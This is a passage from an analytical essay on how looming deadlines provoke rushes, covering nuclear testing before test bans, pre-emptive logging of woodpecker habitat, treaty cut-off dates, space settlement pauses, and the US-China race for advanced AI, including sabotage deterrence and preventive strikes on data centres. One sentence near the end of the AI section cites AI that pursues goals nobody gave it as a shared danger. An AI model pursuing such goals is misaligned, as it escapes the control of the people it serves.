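
Unlike the hamlets in Vietnam, the ground near Kumsong stayed with the side that took it, because both armies stopped fighting when the armistice began. China could also put off the armistice until its offensive was finished, which nobody would be able to do with a freeze caused by the end of invention.

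### Nuclear tests before the ban

A country that conducts a nuclear test just before a ban permanently keeps what it learned, whereas a captured village can be retaken.

The clearest rush was in nuclear testing in 1958. In late August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests from 31 October. Between mid-September and 30 October the United States set off 37 devices in Nevada, compared with 32 in all of 1957. Some of these tests were already planned, but the pace is hard to explain without the deadline.

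In the 1990s the expected cut-off for nuclear testing was the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996. France had stopped testing in 1992. In June 1995 its new president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight more tests, to be finished by the following May, after which France would sign. It carried out six between September 1995 and January 1996, despite riots in Tahiti and boycotts of French wine. The French government said it needed the tests to check a new warhead and to collect data for computer simulations that would replace testing. The deadline explains the timing very well but not the whole decision, because the previous president, François Mitterrand, had faced the same deadline and refused to test.

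China's rate of nuclear testing barely changed as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty approached. It tested twice in 1992, once in 1993 and twice a year from 1994 to 1996, then announced a moratorium on the day of its last test. The treaty probably explains why China refused to join the moratorium that other nuclear powers were observing, and why it stopped when it did.

India's case is harder to judge. In December 1995 American officials saw signs of test preparations in the Rajasthan desert and persuaded the Indian government not to go ahead. India then refused to sign the test ban treaty, and tested five devices on 11 and 13 May 1998. It faced no legal deadline because it had not signed, but it expected growing pressure. The treaty could not take effect until 44 named countries, including India, had ratified it, and it provided for a conference from September 1999 on how to bring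 it into force. The coming ban is a good explanation for the 1995 preparations, but the 1998 election is a better explanation for the tests that year. A party that had long wanted an openly nuclear India took office in March and carried out the tests within two months. Pakistan held its own tests before the end of May.

The deadline was less firm than any of these governments had reason to expect. A quarter-century later, the treaty had still not come into force.

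### Cutting trees before the woodpeckers arrive

The statistics on forests are better than those on wars. The red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird of the American South, nests in old pines. Once it settles on private land, the Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to damage its habitat there. In the 1980s, protecting one colony could cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in lost timber. An owner who had suitable trees but no woodpeckers was not yet restricted, and could stay that way by cutting the trees before the birds came.

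In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act* (2003), Lueck and Michael examined 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina that government foresters had surveyed in 1984 and 1990. They counted the woodpecker colonies near each plot and tested whether owners with more colonies nearby were more likely to cut their trees, controlling for the trees' age, species and value, the quality of the land and the type of owner.

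| Age of trees in years | Chance of cutting with no colonies within 15 miles, % | With 7 colonies, % | With 171 colonies, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27.8 | 28.0 | 33.8 |
| 50 | 44.1 | 44.3 | 50.9 |
| 70 | 61.5 | 61.7 | 67.8 |

Many nearby colonies raised the chance of cutting by six or seven percentage points and led owners to cut their trees about three years younger on average. Lueck and Michael suspect that most owners changed nothing and a few changed a lot. The average would fall by three years if a tenth of owners cut their trees at 40 years instead of 70 and the rest changed nothing. One landowner, Ben Cone, started cutting his pines when they were 40 years old instead of 80.

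They estimate that owners cut between 5,000 and 15,000 acres early, out of 961,000 acres of suitable pine. That is at most 1.6 per cent, but under ideal conditions the cut acres could have housed 25 to 76 colonies, and the state's largest population had only 371 colonies.

The study's survey may have missed other differences between landowners near woodpeckers and those farther away. The effect of colonies within five miles, which should worry an owner most, was not statistically significant. But Zhang, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that owners near known or suspected habitat were more likely to cut their timber, and more likely to clear-cut when they did.

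These owners faced a risk that birds might turn up, but no fixed deadline. A definite announcement seems to produce a much bigger rush. When North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual yearly amount within a few months. Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) reports that landowners in the town of Boiling Spring Lakes started applying to clear their lots that year, as soon as officials said they were mapping woodpecker habitat. *More on ESA-Induced Habitat Loss*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that the town issued 368 tree-cutting permits within months.

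The early cutting seems to have faded in the 1990s. Lueck and Michael (2004) found little sign of it in data from that decade. In 1992 federal officials drafted guidelines that halved the acreage an owner had to protect for each colony. From 1995 they also promised that owners who looked after their existing birds would face no new restrictions if more arrived. Either change could explain the result, since both reduced what an owner stood to lose by waiting.

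### Setting the date in the past

The people who write a rule can avoid a rush by counting only what people had before they heard about it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members have to give up nuclear weapons. India gained no legal status by testing in 1974. A cut-off date after the treaty opened, such as one in 1970, would have given a country with a half-finished bomb a strong reason to hurry.

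The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects the members that have promised not to build weapons, and can report violations to the UN Security Council, where the five recognised nuclear powers all hold vetoes. But a country can stay out of the treaty, as India, Pakistan and Israel did, or leave, as North Korea announced it would in 2003, three years before its first test. The cut-off date also determines only legal status, and an unrecognised bomb deters an enemy just as well as a recognised one. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology exempted India from their ban on selling to states outside the treaty, so after a long wait India had both its weapons and access to most nuclear trade.

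American fisheries use the same idea on a smaller scale. When a regional fishery council starts considering a limit on the number of boats, the federal fisheries agency can publish a notice setting a *control date*, usually the day the notice is published. The agency warns that anyone who starts fishing there after that date may get no credit for it when the council hands out permits or shares of the catch. Without the warning, people would buy boats and catch fish they didn't otherwise want, just to build up a record.

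The agency can enforce this because it issues the permits, and the Coast Guard can stop a boat that doesn't have one. But the council doesn't have to use the date it announced, and a date becomes harder to defend as it gets older. On the Pacific coast, the council set a control date in November 2003, but the new catch shares did not start until 2011. Companies that had fished more in the meantime sued, and a judge ruled that the agency had not justified ignoring those years. The agency reconsidered but kept its cut-off, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2016. If the companies had won, fishermen elsewhere would have learned to ignore the next control date.

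### Acts that do not count

Two countries that claim the same island have an incentive to put up flags, lighthouses and police stations on it. International courts discourage this by setting a *critical date*, usually the day the dispute took definite shape, and giving no weight to anything the parties did later to improve their case.

Indonesia and Malaysia, for example, both claimed Ligitan and Sipadan, two tiny islands off Borneo. The International Court of Justice decided in 2002 that the dispute dated from 1969. It therefore disregarded the diving resort built on Sipadan after that date, and gave both islands to Malaysia because of much older acts, such as British colonial rules on collecting turtle eggs.

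The court could do this only because both governments had agreed to let it decide. From 2013, China built about 3,200 acres of artificial land on disputed reefs in the South China Sea. An international tribunal ruled in 2016 that such building could not change a reef's legal status. China had refused to take part in the case, and it rejected the ruling and kept its new runways, which fighter jets could still use.

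The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has a similar rule that doesn't depend on a judge. Seven countries had claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. Those three had been competing to open bases and post offices, and in 1952 an Argentine party fired a machine gun over the heads of British men landing at Hope Bay. Under Article IV, nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and no country can make a new one. The treaty neither accepts nor rejects the existing claims.

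The members enforce the treaty themselves. Each leading member can send observers to any station at any time, and a dispute goes to court only if everyone involved agrees. Most comply because they would lose more from a renewed scramble than they could gain by starting one.

Some governments have still hedged against the treaty's collapse. Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its base at Hope Bay, where in January 1978 she gave birth to the first person known to have been born on the continent. The birth did nothing for Argentina's claim under the treaty, but it might help if the treaty ended. The treaty also gives countries a reason to build in Antarctica, because a country that joins later gets a vote only while it does substantial research there, such as by setting up a station.

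Nobody has fought over Antarctica since. I would not put much weight on this, because the continent is cold, remote and so far not worth mining. A territory with plenty of accessible oil would have been a harder test.

### When nobody can enforce the date

Suppose North and South agree that nothing either seizes from today will count as its property. In year nine, North lands on the empty island anyway. South correctly protests that the landing is void, but North still holds the island when holdings freeze a year later.

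Most of these rules make a late grab worthless because whoever makes it will later need someone else to approve the claim, as a fisherman needs a permit. But when holdings freeze because defence is strong, the holder can keep what they seized without anyone's approval. A rule against late grabs then works only if the other side can reverse the seizure before the freeze, as the South Vietnamese army did with most of Landgrab 73, or can make the holder regret it afterwards.

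A rule can prevent a grab even if enforcement isn't certain. In the earlier example, South needs more than about a 42 per cent chance of keeping the land to make a grab worthwhile, so a rule that North would enforce six times out of ten is enough to deter it. But enforcement takes time. If North needs a year to expel an intruder, it can't expel anyone who arrives in the last twelve months, so the rule fails when a grab is most tempting. If machines that both sides trust enforced a treaty, as MacAskill proposes, they would have to react within days.

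Punishment after the freeze is less promising because it depends on owners needing something from the others, such as trade or technology. India lived with sanctions until other countries lifted them, and a country that had already invented everything it could and held a large share of the Sun's energy would need its neighbours much less than India did.

The parties can pick a baseline for such a rule without knowing when the freeze will come, so an unannounced freeze is less of a problem than it seems. They could declare today that any future division will start from what each of them holds today. It would be wise to do so before the talks begin, because news of a coming rule can cause a rush, as it did in Boiling Spring Lakes.

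It is hard to get the side with less to accept a baseline based on holdings. India has long complained that the Non-Proliferation Treaty divides countries by whether they tested a nuclear weapon before its cut-off date. A baseline that ignores present holdings, such as shares in proportion to today's population, might be easier to accept. It would also remove the reason to race, because spending more would no longer raise anybody's share.

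### Delaying the settlement of space

MacAskill and some other writers on the long-term future have suggested that humanity put off settling other star systems until it has agreed how to share them. Governments tried something like this with the deep seabed. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly declared that nobody should mine the ocean floor beyond national waters until an international system governed it, and that it would recognise no claims made before then. The United States and most other industrial countries voted against the declaration.

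Their companies went on exploring during the 1970s. When governments agreed on a system in 1982, they gave special rights to "pioneer investors" who had spent at least $30 million by the start of 1983. So those who had ignored the spirit of the delay did better than those who had respected it. The United States stayed outside the system and relied on its own mining law of 1980, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under it. Commercial mining had still not begun by then, probably more because of its cost than because of the resolution.

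A pause in space settlement could fail in the same way. If the powers agree only to wait, each has a reason to spend the time building launchers so that it can leave first when the pause ends. To prevent this, they would also have to agree on each one's share, or at least that nobody will get a larger share for being better prepared.

They would also have to enforce the pause before launch, because nobody is likely to catch a probe that left last year at 99 per cent of the speed of light, whereas South Vietnam could send troops back to Sa Huynh. Enforcement might be manageable at first, since launching probes on a large scale takes an enormous amount of energy and inspectors could watch the few places that collect it. It would become harder if launches came to need much less energy. A single probe that can copy itself might be enough to claim many stars, so a violation that would be trivial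 in a fisheries agreement could be decisive here.

Waiting itself loses very little. The expansion of the universe slowly carries galaxies out of reach, but the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the loss at only about one part in five billion a year. A hundred years of talks would reduce what everybody together could reach by about a fifty-millionth. A government that cares about the distant future could easily accept that, as long as it was confident that nobody else had already left.

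## The race for advanced AI as a closing window

Many American politicians and AI executives describe advanced AI as a race that one country could win for good. President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote both statements but doubt that China is yet racing in the same way. If the winner's lead would last, the loser's window could close long before technology stops advancing.

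### A lasting lead while invention continues

The argument for a lasting lead usually starts from an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better systems, which then build better ones still. A country slightly ahead at the start could reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, while its rival's systems were still at roughly the human level. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive and that the resulting military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. The paper also sets out the stronger claim that, beyond a certain point, the leader could keep or widen its lead indefinitely.

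Writers on AI call this a *decisive strategic advantage*. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define it as a country's ability to get its way "across all levers of power" and to stay in that position indefinitely. They think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible.

A decisive advantage would freeze power differently from technological maturity, because invention would continue. The leader would keep inventing faster than anyone else and use its inventions to keep the others behind. Maturity might come centuries later or never. South would also fare worse than in the original example, where it ended up with 20 per cent of the military strength. If its rival gained a decisive advantage, South could expect to end up with almost none.

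### Attacking to keep a monopoly

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether AGI could tempt states into war. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, lists their four variables: what kind of shift in power a state expects, how well preventive measures would work, what they would cost, and whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable. Fearon's model of one last shift includes the size of the shift and the cost of war, but not the effectiveness of an attack, because it assumes that a war settles the dispute permanently. An attack on a rival's data centres might only delay the shift in power.

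Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios for preventive military action. They concluded that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, while a state that fears a rival's AGI has to act on a forecast. A state with a monopoly on AGI may also be stronger by then and have less to fear from retaliation. In Bas and Coe's model of spreading weapons technology, described earlier, a leader whose rival may catch up has the same preventive motive.

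That motive disappears if war would do too much damage. In the earlier example, losing the monopoly would cut the leader's chance of winning from 80 to 50 per cent. If the damage to each side would exceed 15 per cent of the value of everything at stake, the leader has no reason to attack, even if its rival is certain to catch up next year. If the monopoly made victory certain, the threshold would be 25 per cent. The damage from a nuclear war would far exceed either threshold. The danger is therefore greatest if the rival has no nuclear weapons, or if the leader thinks AGI will protect it from them. Even so, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly.

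### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal for keeping the peace relies on the threat of preventive attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone. According to Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they expect these powers to stop the rival with cyberattacks on its data centres or even physical strikes on its computing and energy infrastructure. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. No state should gain from a bid for dominance if every state expects its rivals to sabotage such a bid.

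The idea has a sound basis in the theory of preventive war. Sabotage takes far fewer lives and resources than war, and it directly targets the shift in power that South fears. If South can see North's programme and wreck it at any time, North has little to gain from starting. As Debs and Monteiro found for military build-ups in general, this works less well when the rival can hide what it is doing. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

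Unlike a nuclear attack, an AI project can also become dangerous without any visible change, so South has to decide which training run counts as a bid for dominance. If it sets the limit by computing power, North's researchers may find a method that needs less. If it waits for clear signs of an intelligence explosion, it may have only weeks left to act.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr assessed the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (RAND, 2025). Karl Mueller also discussed the general problem of deterring such attacks in an essay for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He writes that an explicit red line makes a threat easier to believe but also lets the opponent go right up to the line safely. A vague threat might keep the opponent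 further away, but leaders have often failed to carry out their threats.

Unclear thresholds make sabotage dangerous for the attacker as well. Mueller is sure that some attacks would be too small or too ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response, but neither side can know in advance how large an attack could be without provoking one. North may therefore cross South's threshold without realising it, and South may respond with an attack that crosses North's.

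Threatening to sabotage South's AI in return may not deter South either. Mueller compares South's position to that of a chess player who would give up a rook to take the opponent's queen. If South is about to lose the race anyway, it loses little when both programmes are destroyed.

Sabotage also tends to delay the race rather than end it. Suppose North is six months ahead and South's attack sets it back a year. South now leads by six months, so North has the same reason to attack that South had. If every attack stays small, the two could hold each other back for years, much as Hendrycks and his co-authors intend. But if each attack has a 2 per cent chance of leading to a major war, the chance that twenty attacks lead to one is about one in three.

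The delay from bombing data centres depends on how fast the victim can rebuild and how it uses the machines that survive. If a country's computing capacity doubles every year, destroying half of it sets the country back one year, and destroying nine-tenths sets it back a little over three. But if the country's leading AI project was using only a quarter of the machines, the government could cancel the benefit of the attack by giving that project all the surviving ones. If half survived, the project would have twice as many machines as before. An attacker could prevent this only by bombing repeatedly or by also cutting off the supply of chips, and either would look much more like a war.

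### Why the case for racing implies a danger of war

Those who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage and that China is racing to get it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that these assumptions also imply a serious danger of war. If the Chinese government believes that an American superintelligence would leave China helpless, it has a strong reason to attack before the Americans succeed.

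A supporter of racing can escape this conclusion only by giving up part of the case for racing. If China is not racing, the United States has much less reason to race. If Chinese spies can copy American work, China has less reason to attack, but the United States will not get the lead it wants. If spying fails, China will fall behind and have more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman also consider the possibility that China would not attack because it thinks it is likely enough to win the race. This would keep the peace for a while, as optimism on both sides does when rivals wait for a deadline. The peace would be at risk again once the Chinese government saw that it was losing.

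They also cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the runners-up regularly fought each other or the leader directly. This shows that players readily go to war in such a race, but they had no real cities to lose, so governments may be more cautious.

The argument works only against people who believe AGI would bring a decisive advantage. Somebody who expects AGI to make the United States moderately richer and safer can favour a race without expecting China to risk everything to stop it. The advantage would not have to be permanent. A two-year lead would frighten China just as much if the United States could use it to overthrow the Chinese government.

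In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) uses game theory to reach a similarly gloomy result. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so both choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse.

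It is surprising that repetition makes things worse, because rivals who meet repeatedly can usually keep the peace by threatening to retaliate. A small example shows how the prospect of a permanent lead could weaken that threat. Suppose each country earns 3 a year if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do. A country that sabotages a peaceful rival earns 4 that year, after which both sabotage each other for good. Peace then holds as long as each country's discount factor is at least 0.5. Now suppose the first sabotage might also give the saboteur a permanent lead worth 5 a year. If the chance of that is 20 per cent, peace requires a discount factor of about 0.71. At one in three or more, no amount of patience is enough, because the saboteur may never have to face retaliation.

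Root also considers dangers that both countries share, such as misuse or AI that pursues goals nobody gave it. If these dangers grow as both sides race, cooperation can become worthwhile again, which fits the earlier result about the chance of ruin.

### Whether nuclear retaliation would survive

James Fearon, whose model of preventive war underlies most of the examples so far, doubts that AGI would bring a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. In his essay in the same 2025 collection, he argues that nuclear weapons changed world politics because a country can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of the population of the United States, yet its weapons make it very hard to invade. It would remain so even if AGI made the American economy two or more times larger.

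A country with AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them to escape this. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at almost the same time. If the enemy has a hundred weapons and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the attacker has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all.

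The attacker also could not be sure of the 99 per cent. Nobody can rehearse such a strike against the real target, and Fearon does not see how AGI could reliably estimate the odds of an operation that depends on thousands of untested steps. The defender can make the problem harder by adding decoys, moving weapons at random or disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. If AGI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could put its own in Lake Superior.

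Fearon sees a perfect missile defence as no easier to achieve. Missiles that change course unpredictably could overwhelm the defences, and a desperate government could smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country. He notes that governments have failed to stop drug smuggling despite great efforts.

Nuclear weapons limit what a stronger country can demand as well as what it can conquer. An interview on nuclear deterrence by Luisa Rodriguez gives the example of Russia, whose economy is about one-fifteenth the size of America's. When Russia cares enough about an issue, it can still threaten steps that raise the risk of nuclear war. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the side that cares more may win even if it is weaker.

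If he is right, nuclear weapons would make a country's hold on its homeland nearly permanent, however far ahead its rival got. South would have little reason to start a war for its own survival, but it would have more to fear over territory that North wanted more than South did. For example, the United States might hesitate to risk its cities for Taiwan, and any government might hesitate to risk its own for a share of Mercury. A lead in AI could therefore still decide who got the unclaimed resources in space.

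Fearon's argument is less reassuring about the transition, because he accepts that AGI could weaken a country's existing nuclear forces before it had built new ones. If North could use a new way of tracking submarines in two years and South needed four to respond, South would be exposed for two years. Fearon thinks a planned first strike in that period is unlikely, because no government could test it and few would think it worth the risk. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

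Rendall and colleagues object to how Fearon handles superintelligence. Fearon doubts the value of trying to define something that people cannot yet conceive of, and prefers to ask what no machine could do. They reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Evidence available today cannot settle this disagreement, because Fearon can show that every known route around nuclear weapons has a plausible countermeasure, but he cannot rule out that a superintelligence would find another. He concedes that highly effective mind control would defeat his argument.

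### What leaders believe

South's leaders may attack even if Fearon is right, because they will act on what they believe about AGI. Mueller's essay centres on this point. He thinks the race would lead to war only if AI made some leaders more interested in using force and those leaders also concluded that an attack was worthwhile. He compares a Chinese government facing decisive defeat in the race to Japan's leaders in 1941.

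Other beliefs would restrain leaders. Rendall and colleagues think leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, at least until they see some evidence of it. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they expect the danger to be highest if a rival's AI were plainly improving itself very fast. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them, in which case bombing American laboratories would destroy the work China hoped to copy.

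Import AI concludes that people who warn governments about the power of AI may be making a preventive attack more likely. It quotes a finding from Burdette and Demelash's paper that such attacks are most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military power, especially if they also expect the changes to be rapid and the first country's advantage to last. Mueller advises whichever country is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI will do for it. He admits that the American government has limited influence over such claims, because AI companies attract investors by promising as much as they can.

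Keeping governments ignorant of the technology would be a poor solution, because they would then learn about it suddenly, in the middle of a crisis. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when neither side knows how far the other has got. She thinks getting through it quickly and openly could make miscalculation less likely. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed itself is the danger, because rivals in a hurry neglect safety and a state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may feel it has to strike first. Under the theory, Brundage has the better case if a fast race favours one side, and Kreps does if both sides reach AGI together.

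Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the two countries to reach each milestone at nearly the same time. They also think the leading country will be less tempted to use its lead because it will be unsure how large the lead is and how long it will last. This uncertainty may not reassure the country behind, which may prepare for the worst.

### Reassurance and resilience

If South fears what North will do with its lead, North could try to show that it would leave South alone. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this. They use "trampling" to mean using AI to destroy another country's independence. They observe that an adversary would fear being trampled only if it believed that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use it to trample others.

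Suppose South thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the advantage is possible, an 80 per cent chance that North would get it if so, and a 50 per cent chance that North would then trample South. South's total risk of being trampled is 20 per cent. Suppose also that sabotaging North's project would halve this risk. If South cares only about surviving, sabotage is worthwhile if its chance of causing a ruinous war is below about 11 per cent. If North's reassurances halve South's estimate of the chance that North would trample it, that limit falls to about 5 per cent. North can therefore make an attack much less attractive without convincing South completely.

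Patell and Guest expect two problems with a country's promises. A country that would suffer badly for breaking a promise today may suffer little once AI has made it enormously rich and powerful. Leaders and their aims also change, so the next president may ignore a promise that the last one made sincerely. This is Fearon's commitment problem, made worse by the size of the expected shift in power.

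Another option is for North to adopt measures that would make it difficult or impossible to trample South, whatever a future government wanted. Some are legal or technical, such as rules about the use of AI in war, or training AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. Others depend on inventions that do not exist yet. These would be more convincing, but North would have to put them in place while South could still check them.

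In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) criticise all-out racing based on the belief that the first country to reach AGI will have an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage. They suggest that the United States prepare to survive the transition, whatever form it takes, by making its AI industry harder to disable and developing ways of countering an enemy's AI-enabled weapons quickly. The strategy would neither slow AI down nor try to win the race. It borrows from the Cold War, when the superpowers built nuclear forces that could survive an attack so that neither had to strike first.

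Resilience has an advantage over sabotage as a way to keep the peace, because a data centre with good backup power doesn't threaten anyone. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to great powers threatening to attack each other's AI. But resilience can create another closing window, because it makes threats of sabotage less effective. If South had been counting on its ability to stop North, it might act before North finished protecting its machines.

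### A proposal to consider strikes

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. Its executive summary recommends that officials use a simulated scenario to work out when and how they might intervene to keep China from building AGI, and that they prepare to steal or copy the technology if China builds it first. The possible interventions include diplomacy, spying, cyberattacks and military strikes, and some would take place before China had built AGI. The summary is more cautious than the press coverage, which presented the report as a call to consider bombing Chinese data centres.

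Stokes was thinking of a surprise Chinese breakthrough that overturned the American lead, which one estimate put at a few months. He acknowledged that strikes could start a general war, and said officials should work out what intelligence they would need to justify a strike. William Hartung, an arms analyst, objected that it would be extremely reckless to bomb data centres because of what China might or might not do with them later.

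Data centres are already military targets. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States. But neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, so the attacks are weak evidence of what would happen if the United States bombed China.

The CNAS report also contains a good argument against strikes. Stokes maintains that AGI would not automatically make its owner dominant. A country would have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, which could be slow, expensive or sometimes impossible. If this took several years, the United States would have time to copy the technology, so it would gain much less from bombing China on the day of a breakthrough. Stealing the technology would be far less dangerous than a strike, though it would not help if a lead of a few months were decisive.

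The report also recommends talks. In May 2026 Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for more discussion. Such a channel could help each side judge how close the other was to AGI, but a government planning a surprise would have a strong reason to use it to mislead.

### How long a lead would have to last

Most arguments about war over AI do not require a permanent lead, even when their authors expect one.

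| Argument | How long the lead has to last |
|---|---|
| A leader could stay ahead for good (the claim in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*) | Indefinitely |
| Expecting an enduring advantage drives an all-out race (Frelinger and Mueller) | A long time, but only in leaders' minds |
| Rivals will sabotage a bid for dominance (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | Long enough to threaten a rival's survival |
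| Racing gives the rival a reason to attack (Katzke and Futerman) | Long enough to defeat the rival |
| A state may attack to keep its monopoly (Burdette and Demelash) | Only until the rival catches up |
| Each side gains by sabotaging the other (Root's simplest game) | No lasting lead needed |

A country has a motive to defend a monopoly only if the monopoly is temporary. If the country were certain to stay ahead forever, it would not need to attack anyone to keep its lead.

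A short lead can be as frightening as a permanent one if the leader can use it to do something irreversible. If North could disarm South during a two-year lead, South would gain nothing by matching North's AI in the third year. The same is true in the earlier model of a temporary peak in power.

If North could only trade on better terms or win a few disputes during those two years, South could recover most of its losses later. Even a large North lead would give South little reason to risk a nuclear war. So how long North stays ahead matters less than whether it can do permanent harm while ahead, which is why Fearon's claim that nuclear deterrence would survive is so important.

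The length of the lead matters much more for reassurance. Patell and Guest point out that if South expects to catch up, North's promise of restraint has to hold only until then. A promise with a 2 per cent chance of breaking down each year would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting through a five-year lead, but only a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century.
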